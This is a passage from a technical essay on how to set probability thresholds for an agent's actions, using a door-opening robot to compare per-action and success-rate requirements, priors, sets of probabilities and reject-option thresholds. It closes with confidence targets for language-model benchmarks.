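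success rate = sum over ℓ of μ(the agent acts at ℓ | it acts) × μ(the action is safe | the agent acts at ℓ).

If safety is independent of the action given ℓ, the last factor equals μ(safe | ℓ), the agent's own probability of safety. The right side is then the average of that probability over the runs in which the agent acts. Zamir and Moses describe the argument as a variant of Jeffrey conditionalization, which computes an event's probability by averaging its probabilities over the possible outcomes of an experiment. Fischer and Zuck had already observed in 1988 that, in coordinated attack, the attacking agent's average belief must reach the required probability.

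Under the same conditions, the per-action requirement implies the success-rate requirement, because an average of numbers that are all at least θ is itself at least θ. A success rate of θ implies that the agent's probability is at least θ in at least one local state in which it acts, because an average cannot exceed all of its terms. If the agent acts when its probability is below its current success rate, it lowers that rate, which is why Alice's rate rose when she stopped firing after a "No".

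### When the agent chooses at random

The independence condition says that, for every local state ℓ,

μ(safe and the agent acts | ℓ) = μ(safe | ℓ) × μ(the agent acts | ℓ).

The condition can fail when an agent randomises. In Zamir and Moses's simplest counterexample, an agent performs one of two actions, α or α′, with probability 1/2 each, and the requirement for performing α is "the agent is not performing α". Before the agent knows which action it will perform, it assigns probability 1/2 to this requirement being met. The agent's confidence is therefore 1/2 every time it performs α, but the success rate is 0.

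The condition in this example is artificial, but the same thing can happen with a realistic one. Suppose a lift is loaded to its limit, and a delivery robot enters it with probability 0.01 and otherwise waits for the next one. The robot is required to enter only if the probability that the lift will not be overloaded in the next ten seconds is at least 0.99. Before the robot makes its random choice, that probability is 0.99, because that is the probability that it stays outside. The robot therefore satisfies the requirement whenever it enters, even though entering always overloads the lift.

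Zamir and Moses prove that either of two conditions rules this out. The first is that the action is deterministic, meaning that the agent's local state determines whether it acts. If the robot always enters when it is in local state ℓ, conditioning on ℓ already accounts for its entering. The second is that safety depends only on the run up to the present, as "the room is empty now" does. The agent's random choice depends only on its local state, so it carries no further information about the past.

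A writer who cannot rely on either condition can replace μ(safe | ℓ) in the requirement with μ(safe | the agent acts at ℓ). The lift robot then violates the requirement, because the probability that it is safe given that it enters is 0. The per-action requirement now implies the success-rate requirement even for agents that randomise, because the equation from the law of total probability already contains μ(safe | the agent acts at ℓ) as a factor.

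### How much a good average can hide

Even if an agent succeeds in a fraction θ of the runs in which it acts, its probability of success when it acts may rarely reach θ. Zamir and Moses prove that the share of those runs in which it reaches θ can be arbitrarily small. Their construction uses two agents and a hidden bit, and can easily be adapted to an example with a door.

Suppose a room is empty with probability 0.99, and a caretaker knows whether it is. If somebody is in the room, the caretaker sends the robot the message "good morning". If the room is empty, the caretaker usually sends "good morning" too, but about one time in a hundred sends "the room is empty" instead. The robot opens the door whatever message it gets. The possible runs are:

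| Room | Message | Probability of the run | Robot's probability that the room is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| occupied | "good morning" | 0.01 | 0.9899 |
| empty | "good morning" | 0.98 | 0.9899 |
| empty | "the room is empty" | 0.01 | 1 |

After "good morning", the robot's probability is 0.98 / 0.99 = 0.9899, just under 0.99. At θ = 0.99, its success rate meets the requirement exactly, but its probability reaches the threshold in only 1 per cent of runs. If the caretaker sends the informative message in only one run in ten thousand, the success rate stays at 0.99, but the probability reaches the threshold in only 0.01 per cent of runs.

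Here the robot misses the threshold by only 0.0001. Large shortfalls have to be rare, because they would lower the average. Zamir and Moses show that if the success rate is at least 1 − δε, then the agent's probability is at least 1 − ε in at least a share 1 − δ of the runs in which it acts. Otherwise, its probability would be below 1 − ε in more than a share δ of these runs. Even if it were 1 in all the others, the average, and therefore the success rate, would be below 1 − δε.

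If δ equals ε, a success rate of 1 − ε² guarantees a probability of at least 1 − ε in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the runs in which the agent acts.

| Success rate when acting | The agent's probability is at least | in at least this share of acting runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 90 per cent |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 99 per cent |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 99.9 per cent |

Zamir and Moses say that such an agent "probably approximately knows" that the condition holds. When ε = 0, the agent must assign probability 1 to safety whenever it acts. In their finite systems, this amounts to Moses's theorem that an agent must know the preconditions of its actions.

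In the general version, a higher guaranteed probability covers a smaller share of the acting runs. A success rate of 0.99 also guarantees a probability of at least 0.5 in 98 per cent of the acting runs, or at least 0.95 in 80 per cent of them. These are minimums, and Alice does much better, with a probability of at least 0.99 in 99.1 per cent of the runs in which she fires. But the guarantee cannot be improved in general, because an agent whose probability is 1 in 90 per cent of its acting runs and just under 0.9 in the rest has a success rate of just under 0.99.

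The table helps readers who have a supplier's success rate and want to know how careful the agent was in individual cases. A measured rate of 0.99 is possible even if the robot made one opening in ten at a probability of safety below 0.9, or one in a hundred when it was certain that somebody was there. A success rate below 1 therefore can't show by itself that the agent never acted at such low probabilities.

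### Acting if and only if the probability is high enough

The per-action requirement permits the robot to open the door once it is confident enough, but never obliges it to. A stronger version, "open the door if and only if the probability that the room is empty is at least θ", also obliges the robot to open the door as soon as the probability reaches θ. This version is not only a constraint on programs but also a program itself, which tests the agent's own probability.

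Lang and Zanuttini intend such programs for experts who want to specify an agent's behaviour themselves, for instance because lives or expensive spacecraft are at stake. The programs are short and readable, but the agent must compute probabilities while running them, which can take a long time. Lang and Zanuttini point out that this delay matters less for slow machines such as the Mars rover Curiosity.

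The difference between "only if" and "if and only if" is easy to miss in programs that use probability thresholds. In the tiger example, the agent listens once at each of the first four doors, then enters a loop that repeats while every door has a probability above 0.1 of hiding a tiger. It opens doors only inside the loop. In 15 per cent of runs, the agent hears two roars in its first four attempts, so it knows where both tigers are and the other three doors have probability 0. The program as printed then skips the loop and ends without opening any door. This satisfies "only if", because the agent never opens a door that is too risky, but not "if", because it doesn't open a safe one. Opening the door after the loop instead would fix this.

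A single agent that remembers everything it has done and seen can run a program that tests its probability for a fact about the present state, even though such a test looks circular. The probability depends on which runs are possible and how likely they are, the runs depend on what the agent does, and what it does depends on the probability. Lang and Zanuttini give such an agent a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state of the world. After each action and observation, the agent computes its new belief state from the old one, the effects of the action and the chance of the observation. This calculation does not depend on what the program would have done in other circumstances.

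An agent's rule for acting can affect its beliefs if the agent forgets past readings. The earlier robot that sees only the time, its latest reading and whether the door is still closed could infer from a closed door at time 2 that its first reading was an alarm. Under an "if and only if" rule at θ = 0.98, it would therefore open the door after a clear reading at time 1 but not after one at time 2. The same holds at every later time, because the robot always knows that the first reading was an alarm but forgets any clear readings between the first and the latest, so it opens the door at time 1 or never. A robot with a full log would open the door after an alarm followed by three clear readings.

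*Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) explains what it means to implement a program that contains tests of knowledge. An ordinary protocol, in which the agent's actions depend only on its local state, produces a set of runs, and each test is true or false depending on those runs. The protocol implements the program if its actions are exactly those the program prescribes given the test results. A program may have one implementation, several or none.

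A program with a threshold test has exactly one possible set of runs, with their probabilities, if the agents always know the time, the tested fact depends only on the run so far, and the model specifies every probability that the program does not. This is because the runs can be built step by step. The runs up to time m and their probabilities determine the agent's probability of safety at time m, which determines whether it acts, and so how the runs continue to time m + 1. For example, the forgetful robot's behaviour at time 1 determined what it could infer at time 2.

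Without a clock, this construction can fail. Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus (2023), in *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs*, give an example with tests of knowledge. An agent cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0, or tell whether it has already acted. If it knows that x is not 1, it may set x to 3, and if it knows that x is not 3, it may set x to 1. Suppose that x can become 1. Then the agent never knows that x is not 1, so it never sets x to 3. It therefore knows that x is not 3, and may set x to 1, as supposed. The same argument works with 1 and 3 exchanged, so the program has two consistent interpretations and provides no basis for choosing between them.

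A clock is sufficient but not necessary for a program to have a single interpretation. Knapp and colleagues change the example so that the agent may set x to 1 whatever it knows, may set x to 3 if it knows that x is not 1, and may set x to 2 if it knows that x is not 3. Since x can now always become 1, the agent never knows that x is not 1 and so never sets x to 3. It therefore knows that x is not 3 and may set x to 2, so the program has only one interpretation. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi give the general condition, which is that all candidate interpretations that agree on the past must also agree on the result of each test.

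Even when the agent has a clock, a threshold test can go wrong if safety depends on the future. Suppose somebody is waiting outside a door and will walk through as soon as it opens, and a robot's program is "open if and only if the probability that nobody will be in the doorway in the next ten seconds is at least 0.99". This program has no implementation. If the robot opens the door, the person walks through, so the probability is 0 and the program requires the door to stay shut. If the robot keeps the door shut, the probability is 1 and the program requires the robot to open it.

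Suppose instead that somebody is standing in the doorway and steps aside only when the door begins to move, and the condition is that the doorway will be free two seconds from now. Opening the door is right because the person will then step aside, and keeping it shut is also right because the person will then stay. The program therefore has two implementations, and two teams could both follow it but build robots that behave differently.

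Simultaneous actions cause the same problem. If each of two robots may enter a corridor exactly when the other is probably not entering, then either robot could be the one that enters. The simplest solution is to test facts that are already settled, such as who is in the corridor now. If safety has to concern the future, the requirement can use the probability that the action would be safe if the agent performed it. The model's transition probabilities determine this number, whatever the program decides to do at that moment. It is 0 for the person waiting outside, so the door stays shut, and 1 for the person in the doorway, so the door opens.

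### Which requirement to use

The per-action requirement suits cases where each action must be defensible on its own, for example because it may injure a particular person. A robot's near certainty that its other actions were safe does not protect that person.

A drawback of requiring confidence at each action is that whether a program complies depends on the model and on what the agent remembers. Suppose θ = 0.98 and the program opens the door whenever the second reading is clear. The program violates the requirement if the robot keeps both readings but satisfies it if the robot overwrites the first, although the door opens in exactly the same runs. Someone could therefore make a robot comply by deleting its log, so a per-action requirement should also state which observations the agent has to keep.

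The success rate is 0.988 in both cases, since it does not depend on what the robot remembers. It is also much easier to measure, because an inspector can count openings and unsafe openings without knowing any of the robot's probabilities, provided there are enough openings and it eventually becomes clear whether each one was safe. The success-rate requirement therefore suits routine decisions in which only the total matters, such as a machine that throws out defective parts. Its weakness is that safe actions can make up for reckless ones. A robot can raise its success rate by opening the doors of rooms that it knows to be empty, then open a few doors that are much less likely to be safe and still meet the requirement.

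A probability threshold on success over the whole run suits cases in which a single failure ruins the whole outcome, or in which the outcome depends on several agents, as in coordinated attack. It should be combined with a minimum rate of acting, because an agent can otherwise meet the threshold by doing almost nothing.

The per-action and success-rate requirements also work well together if the success rate has the higher threshold. Otherwise, for deterministic actions, the per-action requirement already implies the success-rate requirement. For Alice, one could require a probability of at least 0.95 every time she fires and a success rate of at least 0.998. Her original protocol fails both requirements, and the version in which she doesn't fire after a "No" meets both.

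"If and only if" is better suited to a design than to a requirement. At θ = 0.99, it would force the robot to open the door after two clear readings, even if a third reading had no drawback and would raise the probability from 0.9988 to 0.9999. "Only if", together with a separate requirement on how often the robot must act, lets the designer have the robot take the extra reading.

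## Choosing the prior and testing how far the verdict depends on it

The robot's probability that the room is empty depends on its readings and on its prior, which puts the chance that somebody was in the room at 0.1 before any readings. If an inspector sets that chance at 0.5, the same two clear readings give a probability of only 0.9890 that the room is empty, and the robot may not open the door at θ = 0.99. Both calculations are correct given their priors, so a requirement that fixes θ but not the prior does not settle whether the robot complied.

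### How many readings a prior demands

| Chance that the room is occupied | No reading | One clear | Two clear | Three clear | Clear readings needed at θ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9989 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.9988 | 0.9999 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.9890 | 0.9988 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.514 | 0.909 | 0.9896 | 4 |

In the top row, the robot needs no clear readings, because the prior alone gives a probability of exactly 0.99 and the rule requires at least 0.99. If the rule required more than 0.99, the robot would need one.

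A formula gives the last column for any prior and any θ. The logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of its odds. Each clear reading multiplies the odds by 9.5, so it adds ln 9.5, about 2.25, to the logit. If p is the prior probability of safety, n clear readings reach the threshold when

n ≥ (logit θ − logit p) / ln 9.5.

The logit of 0.99 is 4.60. For p = 0.9, whose logit is 2.20, the right side is 1.07, so the robot needs two clear readings. For p = 0.5, whose logit is 0, the right side is 2.04, so the robot needs three. An alarm lowers the logit by ln 18, or 2.89, which takes about 1.3 clear readings to offset. For a different sensor, the writer replaces 9.5 with that sensor's likelihood ratio for a clear reading.

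Since θ and the prior enter the formula separately, a more pessimistic prior increases the evidence needed by the same amount at every threshold. Raising the prior chance of occupation from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the logit by 2.20, slightly less than one clear reading adds, whether θ is 0.99 or 0.99999. It takes little extra evidence to make up for a bad prior, as long as the robot collects that evidence and the readings are independent.

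### A robot in the wrong building

Suppose a manufacturer designs the robot for offices where one room in ten is occupied and programs it to open a door after two clear readings. A hospital where nine rooms in ten are occupied then buys it. Of 10,000 hospital rooms, 1,000 are empty, and the robot gets two clear readings at about 902 of them. It also gets two false clear readings at about 90 of the 9,000 occupied rooms. The probability that a room is empty when the robot opens the door is therefore 902.5 / 992.5 = 0.909. About one in eleven of the rooms it opens is occupied, whereas the manufacturer expected about one in 800.

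The robot's own figure is still 0.9988 at every one of those doors. Zamir and Moses's theorem that the success rate equals the average probability of safety when the agent acts does not protect the hospital, because both quantities come from the same prior.

An inspector who trusts the sensor's error rates can find the mistake from the robot's log, without opening a door. If a share r of the rooms is occupied, the share of first readings that are clear is 0.95(1 − r) + 0.10r, or 0.95 − 0.85r, so the inspector can solve for r. The share of clear first readings is 0.865 in the offices and 0.185 in the hospital.

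### Estimating the base rate

The base rate is the share of occupied rooms among rooms like the one in question, and the obvious way to estimate it is to count. When there are few rooms to count, the same data can support several priors. Simeone (2026) warns in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* that an agent relying on a naive estimate from a finite sample will generally not choose the best action. He describes two ways to account for sample size. Bayesian inference averages over the possible values of the unknown parameter, weighted by how well they fit the data. The other method collects the plausible distributions in a set and plans for the worst one.

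The difference shows up if staff have checked ten rooms and found them all empty:

- The raw share of occupied rooms is 0. A robot that starts from this prior is certain that every room is empty, so it needs no readings, and no number of alarms will ever change its mind.
- The Bayesian average, starting from equal weight on every base rate between 0 and 1, gives a chance of 1/12, or 0.083, that the eleventh room is occupied. One clear reading then raises the probability of an empty room to 0.9905, which is enough.
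- A base rate as high as 0.26 would still produce ten empty rooms in a row about one time in twenty. If the robot has to allow for that rate, it needs two clear readings.

A prior based on a count also depends on which cases are grouped together. Suppose nine visits in ten happen at night, when a room is occupied with probability 0.05, and one in ten happens by day, when the probability is 0.55. The overall rate is 0.1, and two clear readings again give a probability of 0.9988 that the room is empty. But if the robot can tell day from night, that fact is part of its local state, and its probability must take it into account. After two clear readings, the probability is 0.9994 at night and 0.987 by day, so by day the robot must take a third reading. The overall rate of 0.1 is the right prior only for a robot that cannot tell day from night.

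### The sensor model is part of the prior

The prior assigns probabilities to whole runs, so it covers the sensor's behaviour as well as the room. The table above assumes that the readings are independent given the room's state. Suppose the camera takes one picture and the software analyses it twice, so that the second reading always repeats the first. "Clear, clear" then has probability 0.95 in an empty room and 0.10 in an occupied one, the same as a single "clear". The robot's probability stays at 0.988 and it may not open the door, although its log is the same as it would be with independent readings.

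Partial repetition lowers the probability less than full repetition does. If the second reading has a probability of 0.5 of copying the first and is otherwise independent, the probability after two clear readings is 0.993. The robot may still act unless the probability of copying exceeds 0.84.

Some shared faults limit how confident the robot can become, however many readings it takes. Suppose that in one of every fifty occupied rooms the person sits where the sensor cannot see, so the readings are the same as in an empty room. If the prior probability of an empty room is 0.9, the prior probability of a hidden person is 0.002. The odds that the room is empty can then never exceed 450 to 1, a probability of 0.9978. The robot can still open the door at θ = 0.99 but never at θ = 0.999, although under the formula, which assumes independence, three clear readings would be enough.

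### Choices that have no probability

For some choices, nobody can supply a base rate. Halpern and Tuttle (1993), in *Knowledge, probability, and adversaries*, assign such choices to an adversary, like the one that decided which messages got lost in coordinated attack, and calculate probabilities separately for each choice it might make. Halpern, in *Knowledge and Probability in Distributed Systems*, illustrates the method with Michael Rabin's randomised test of whether a number is prime. The designer wants the test to give the right answer with high probability over its own coin tosses, whatever the input is. Each input therefore gets its own probability space, and nobody has to assume a probability that the input will be, for example, 127,531.

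In the door example, the adversary decides whether somebody is in the room. If the room is occupied, the robot gets two clear readings and opens the door with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the room is empty, opening does no harm. Whichever the adversary chooses, the robot avoids an unsafe opening with probability at least 0.99, so it satisfies the whole-run requirement at θ = 0.99 without any base rate. The requirement is met even in the hospital, where there are 90 unsafe openings across 10,000 rooms. The guarantee is weak, though, because one in eleven of the hospital openings is still unsafe.

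This treatment is a problem for the per-action requirement because any fact the adversary controls then has probability 1 or 0, so the threshold rule becomes the strict one again. Facts that depend on chance, such as whether a motor will jam, keep their probabilities.

The right treatment depends on the agent's opponent, as Halpern explains with a coin toss. Agent 1 tosses a fair coin and sees the result. Agents 2 and 3 see the toss but not the result. Agent 2 could say that the probability of heads is 1/2, or that it is "0 or 1, but I don't know which", the same two answers that came up for Bob in van der Meyden's lecture. Halpern and Tuttle match each answer to an opponent in a betting game. Agent 3 knows no more than agent 2, so if agent 3 offers an even bet on heads, agent 2 breaks even on average, and 1/2 is the right figure. Agent 1 could choose to offer the bet only when the coin shows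 tails, and agent 2 would then lose every time. Against agent 1, he can say only that the probability is 0 or 1.

People usually enter rooms without knowing what the robot's sensor has reported, so they are like agent 3, and the ordinary conditional probability suits the requirement. An intruder who can read the sensor and steps behind the door when it reports "clear" is like agent 1. If there is such an intruder, no number of clear readings justifies a probability of 0.99.

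### Stating the evidence without the prior

One drawback of fixing the adversary's choice is that strong evidence about that choice can leave the probabilities unchanged. *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (Halpern and Pucella, 2014) illustrates this with another coin. Alice picks either a fair coin or a double-headed one, by an unknown method, and tosses it repeatedly. Bob cannot see which coin she picked, so for him the probability that the next toss lands heads is either 1/2 or 1. After he has seen a hundred heads in a row, it is still either 1/2 or 1, although he now has very strong evidence that the coin is double-headed.

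He still needs a prior to turn that evidence into a probability. Halpern and Pucella imagine a coin drawn at random from a barrel that holds one double-headed coin and a billion fair ones. Twenty heads in a row multiply the odds that the coin is double-headed by 2²⁰, about a million, which raises them to only about 1 to 1,000. Forty heads in a row would raise them to about 1,100 to 1.

Their solution is to treat evidence as a function that takes a prior and returns a posterior, the probability after the observation. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* makes the link to adversaries explicit. Each choice the adversary could make acts as a hypothesis, and each hypothesis gives every observation a probability. The weight that an observation lends to a hypothesis h is then

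w(observation, h) = P(observation | h) / sum of P(observation | h′) over all hypotheses h′.

For the room, one clear reading lends the hypothesis "empty" a weight of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 0.905, and two lend it 0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.01) = 0.9890. To combine a weight w with a prior p, one calculates

wp / (wp + (1 − w)(1 − p)).

With w = 0.9890 and p = 0.9, this gives 0.9988. With two hypotheses, the weight equals the posterior for a prior of 1/2, which is why 0.9890 appeared in the earlier table. Halpern and Pucella still advise against thinking of the weight as a probability.

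Separating the sensor's error rates from the base rate lets the supplier vouch for the first and the building's operator vouch for the second. The supplier can use the definition in Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (2005), where a test is (α, β)-reliable if it answers "yes" with probability at least α when the fact being tested is true and at most β when it is false. A "yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable test raises the probability of the fact to at least 0.9 if the prior was at least 0.01. To reach 0.99, the prior has to be at least 0.091.

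The error rates may depend on unknown details. In one example, a robot's sensor reports the distance to a wall correctly half the time, one unit too low a quarter of the time, and one unit too high a quarter of the time. The robot answers "yes" to "is the wall within 10?" whenever the reading is 10 or less. If the wall is at 9 or nearer, it always answers "yes"; at 10 the chance of a "yes" is 3/4, at 11 it is 1/4, and beyond that it is 0. A "yes" can therefore give the claim that the wall is within 10 a weight anywhere from 3/4 to 1, depending on which distances one compares, and a cautious designer would count on 3/4.

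Halpern and Pucella also mention the option of acting on evidence alone, once its weight passes a threshold, and leave the theory of such decisions to later work. For the door, a threshold of 0.99 on the weight would require three clear readings in every building. This rule needs no base rate, but it does not guarantee a minimum success rate. In a building where 99 rooms in 100 are occupied, the probability that a room is empty is still only 0.896 after three clear readings.

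### Requiring the threshold for every prior in a set

Using a prior of 0.5 because nobody knows the base rate assumes a lot, as Halpern (2018) shows in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*. If a coin of unknown bias gets probability 1/2 for heads, and the tosses are treated as independent, then a million tosses will produce between 498,000 and 502,000 heads with probability above 0.999. Somebody who has no idea of the bias should not be so sure. In the same way, giving each of a million rooms an independent 0.5 prior of being occupied implies near certainty that about half of them are occupied.

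Halpern explores the alternative of keeping a set of priors. The lower probability of a fact is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. After an observation, the agent drops the priors that gave the observation probability zero and conditions the rest. Under a robust threshold requirement, the agent may act only if the lower probability of safety after conditioning is at least θ.

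The set of priors has to be written down in full, because its lower and upper probabilities do not determine the lower and upper probabilities after conditioning. Halpern compares two bags of 100 red, blue and yellow marbles. One has at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow, and the other has as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same lower and upper probability for both bags. If somebody draws a marble and reports only that it is not red, the lower probability of blue is 0 for the first bag and 1/2 for the second.

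Widening the set of priors makes the requirement stricter. If the set contains every possible base rate, then whatever the readings, at least one prior makes the room likely enough to be occupied that the robot must keep the door shut, as it would under the strict rule.

Sets of probabilities can also cause dilation, in which an observation widens the range of probabilities whatever its outcome. Suppose the robot has two clear readings and a probability of 0.9988 that the room is empty, and then notices an undocumented light beside the door. The light might be on exactly when the room is occupied, or exactly when it is empty, or it might be unrelated to the room. If the set allows for all of these, the lower probability that the room is empty falls to 0 whether the light is on or off, so the robot loses its permission to act.

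Grünwald and Halpern (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, show that planning for the worst case can give different answers before and after an agent sees a signal, because the two plans assume different opponents. For example, suppose an agent must predict a value that is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise, and it sees a signal whose relation to the value is completely unknown. If it plans before seeing the signal, it always predicts 1 and is wrong a third of the time. If it plans afterwards, the probability that the value is 1 could be anything, so it tosses a coin and is wrong half the time. The first plan is right against a bookie who picks the distribution before the signal appears, and the second is right against one who picks it afterwards and can therefore exploit the signal.

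The light's wiring is fixed before anyone sees what it shows, so the door case resembles the game in which the bookie moves first. A robot that ignores the light has a success rate of 0.9988 under every prior in the set. But a requirement that refers to "everything in the robot's local state" would still keep the door shut. The writer of the requirement can avoid this by listing the observations that count, and should leave out only those whose relation to safety nobody knows.

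Halpern thinks the most serious weakness of using a set of priors is that an agent can fail to learn from evidence. Suppose a coin has bias 1/3 or 2/3, with one prior for each, and 66 of the first 99 tosses land heads. Conditioning each prior leaves the probability of heads on the next toss at 1/3 or 2/3, even though the tosses overwhelmingly favour 2/3. To fix this, he discards every prior that assigned the observations less than some chosen fraction of the highest probability that any prior assigned them.

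If a building's base rate lies between 0.01 and 0.5 and the robot finds the first ten rooms empty, a fraction of 0.01 rules out every base rate above 0.375, and the robot then needs two clear readings instead of three. A larger fraction makes the robot learn faster but increases the risk of ruling out the true base rate.

### What each remedy costs

Another possibility is to leave the prior out of the requirement and report how far the verdict depends on it. The formula for the number of readings, solved for the prior, gives the highest chance of occupation at which the robot may open at θ = 0.99. The figures are rounded down:

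| Clear readings, no alarms | The robot may open if the chance of occupation is at most |
|---|---|
| none | 0.010 |
| one | 0.087 |
| two | 0.476 |
| three | 0.896 |
| four | 0.987 |

For an office with a base rate of about 0.1, the verdict after two readings would survive a small error in that rate, while the verdict after one would flip if the true rate were 0.08. Reporting this sensitivity is useful in an investigation after an accident, where the parties may disagree about the base rate and can see whether their disagreement affects the verdict. It isn't enough to determine what the robot should do, because someone still has to decide which base rates are credible.

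The other remedies do give the robot an answer, at different prices:

| Remedy | What the writer needs | After two clear readings, θ = 0.99 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimated base rate | a count of similar rooms | may open, if the estimate is 0.1 | in the wrong building, the robot's own figures give no warning |
| Every prior in a set | a lowest and a highest credible base rate | may not open, if the set runs from 0.01 to 0.5 | more readings, and rules for learning and for unexplained observations |
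| A whole-run bound for each choice of the adversary | the sensor's error rates only | may open | a large share of the actual openings may be unsafe |

A single estimate is best where there are good records and the robot stays in the buildings they describe. The set needs more readings, but it is the better choice when the robot will go to places nobody has surveyed. The whole-run bound is a useful backstop for either, since it holds however wrong the assumed base rate is.

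### One case worked through

Suppose a company has never surveyed the office buildings where it will send the robot. Its staff agree that the chance that a given room is occupied is between 0.01 and 0.5, but not on a narrower range. The requirement could read: "The robot may open a door only if the probability that the room is empty, given all the robot's logged readings of that room, is at least 0.99 for every prior chance of occupation from 0.01 to 0.5."

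A higher prior chance of occupation always lowers the probability that the room is empty, so only the upper end of the range needs checking. At 0.5, the prior odds that the room is empty are 1. Two clear readings raise the odds to 90.25, short of the required 99, and a third raises them to 857, a probability of 0.9988. The robot therefore needs three clear readings. One alarm raises the number to four, and two raise it to five.

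Because the probability reaches the threshold under every prior in the set, the success rate also reaches it, whichever base rate in the range is true. But the robot takes a third reading in buildings where fewer would have been enough. If it takes a fixed number of readings and opens only when all of them are clear, it opens 90 per cent of empty rooms with two readings and 86 per cent with three.

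The same calculation shows how inaccurate the sensor model can be before the verdict changes. With three readings and a base rate of 0.5, the robot still reaches 0.99 if the sensor wrongly reports "clear" for an occupied room up to 20 per cent of the time, twice the rate the supplier states. Repeated readings are more dangerous than this kind of error. If the third reading copies the second, the probability falls back to 0.9890 and the robot may not open, so the company should also require a separate measurement for each reading.

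The guarantee holds only for base rates within the range. In a building with a base rate of 0.9, three clear readings give 0.9896, which is just below the threshold. The company can watch for such buildings by tracking the share of first readings that are clear, which is 0.525 at a base rate of 0.5. If a building's share stays well below that, its base rate is probably outside the range, and the robot should stop opening doors there until somebody has set a new base rate.

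## Choosing the threshold

A company that has chosen a prior still has to decide how probable safety must be before its robot opens a door. That depends on how much the company would gain from a safe opening and lose from an unsafe one.

### Deriving θ from the stakes

Let G be the gain from acting when the action is safe, and L the loss from acting when it is unsafe, both measured against not acting. If p is the probability of safety, acting changes the expected outcome by

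pG − (1 − p)L.

This is at least zero exactly when

p ≥ L / (L + G),

so the right side is the threshold. In terms of odds, the odds of safety must be at least L / G. If a safe opening saves the office one minute and an unsafe one costs it 99 minutes, θ is 99 / 100.

| Loss as a multiple of the gain | θ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 999 | 0.999 |
| 99,999 | 0.99999 |

A rough estimate of the stakes is often good enough. Multiplying L / G by ten adds ln 10, or 2.30, to the logit of θ, and each clear reading adds 2.25 to the logit of the robot's probability. Misjudging L / G by a factor of ten therefore changes the number of clear readings the robot needs by about one, as long as the sensor can supply further independent readings.

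The comparison with not acting matters more. Suppose the robot is fetching medicine from the room, and leaving the door shut is as bad as losing 49 minutes, whether or not somebody is behind it. Opening the door now avoids this in either case, which adds 49 to G and subtracts 49 from L. Both become 50, and θ falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The threshold therefore depends on the action and the circumstances, so one robot may need several. The formula also assumes that the robot either acts now or doesn't act at all, which leaves out the option of taking another reading first.

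### The reject option in pattern recognition

Researchers in pattern recognition, the study of how machines sort inputs such as scanned letters into classes, reached the same rule by letting a machine withhold an answer. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow (1957) allowed a character reader to reject a character instead of reading it, and gave errors, rejections and correct readings different weights. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the optimum rejection rule and related the machine's error rate to its rejection rate.

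*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) restates the rule using penalties, with the largest for an error, a smaller one for a rejection and the smallest for a correct answer. Let these penalties be 1, T and 0. Accepting an answer that is correct with probability p has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should accept only if 1 − p is less than T, or equivalently, if p is greater than 1 − T. Compared with rejecting, a correct answer gains G = T and an error loses L = 1 − T, so L / (L + G) is also 1 − T. If a clerk needs one minute to type a rejected character, and a misread one causes 100 minutes of trouble later, T is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.99.

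When some errors are worse than others, each answer needs its own threshold. Suppose the robot labels rooms for the cleaners, with a loss of 100 for calling an occupied room empty, 5 for calling an empty room occupied, and 1 for giving no label, because somebody then has to go and look. The robot should write "empty" only if the probability that the room is empty is above 1 − 1/100 = 0.99, but it may write "occupied" if the probability that it is occupied is above 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

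Hu also shows that different tables of costs can lead to exactly the same decisions. For the door, θ = 0.99 sets the ratio at 99 to 1 but leaves the amounts open. G is usually the harder of the two amounts to estimate. Hu notes that the cost of an error may be known from the application, while the cost of a rejection generally is not. A company can ask its insurer what an injury costs, but it probably has no figure for what it loses when a door stays shut.

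A second argument for Chow's rule doesn't require assigning costs. Dalitz's *kNN Confidence and Rejection* describes the rule as optimal because it minimises rejections for a given error rate. The two-reading robot shows why. Opening after two clear readings lets it act in 81 per cent of runs and adds 0.001 to the probability of an unsafe opening. Opening after a clear reading followed by an alarm lets it act in only another 5 per cent of runs and adds 0.009. For any limit the company sets on total risk, the robot acts most often by opening after the records with the highest probability of safety, which are the ones a threshold selects.

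Both arguments assume the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### Confidence targets in language-model tests

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A wrong answer therefore scores the same as abstaining, so L and θ are both 0 and a model maximises its score by always guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers only as right or wrong.

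"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that the instructions for each question state a confidence target t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. With a gain G = 1 and a loss L = t / (1 − t), the threshold L / (L + G) equals t, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's probability of being correct is above t. One of the paper's examples gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to t ≈ 0.67.

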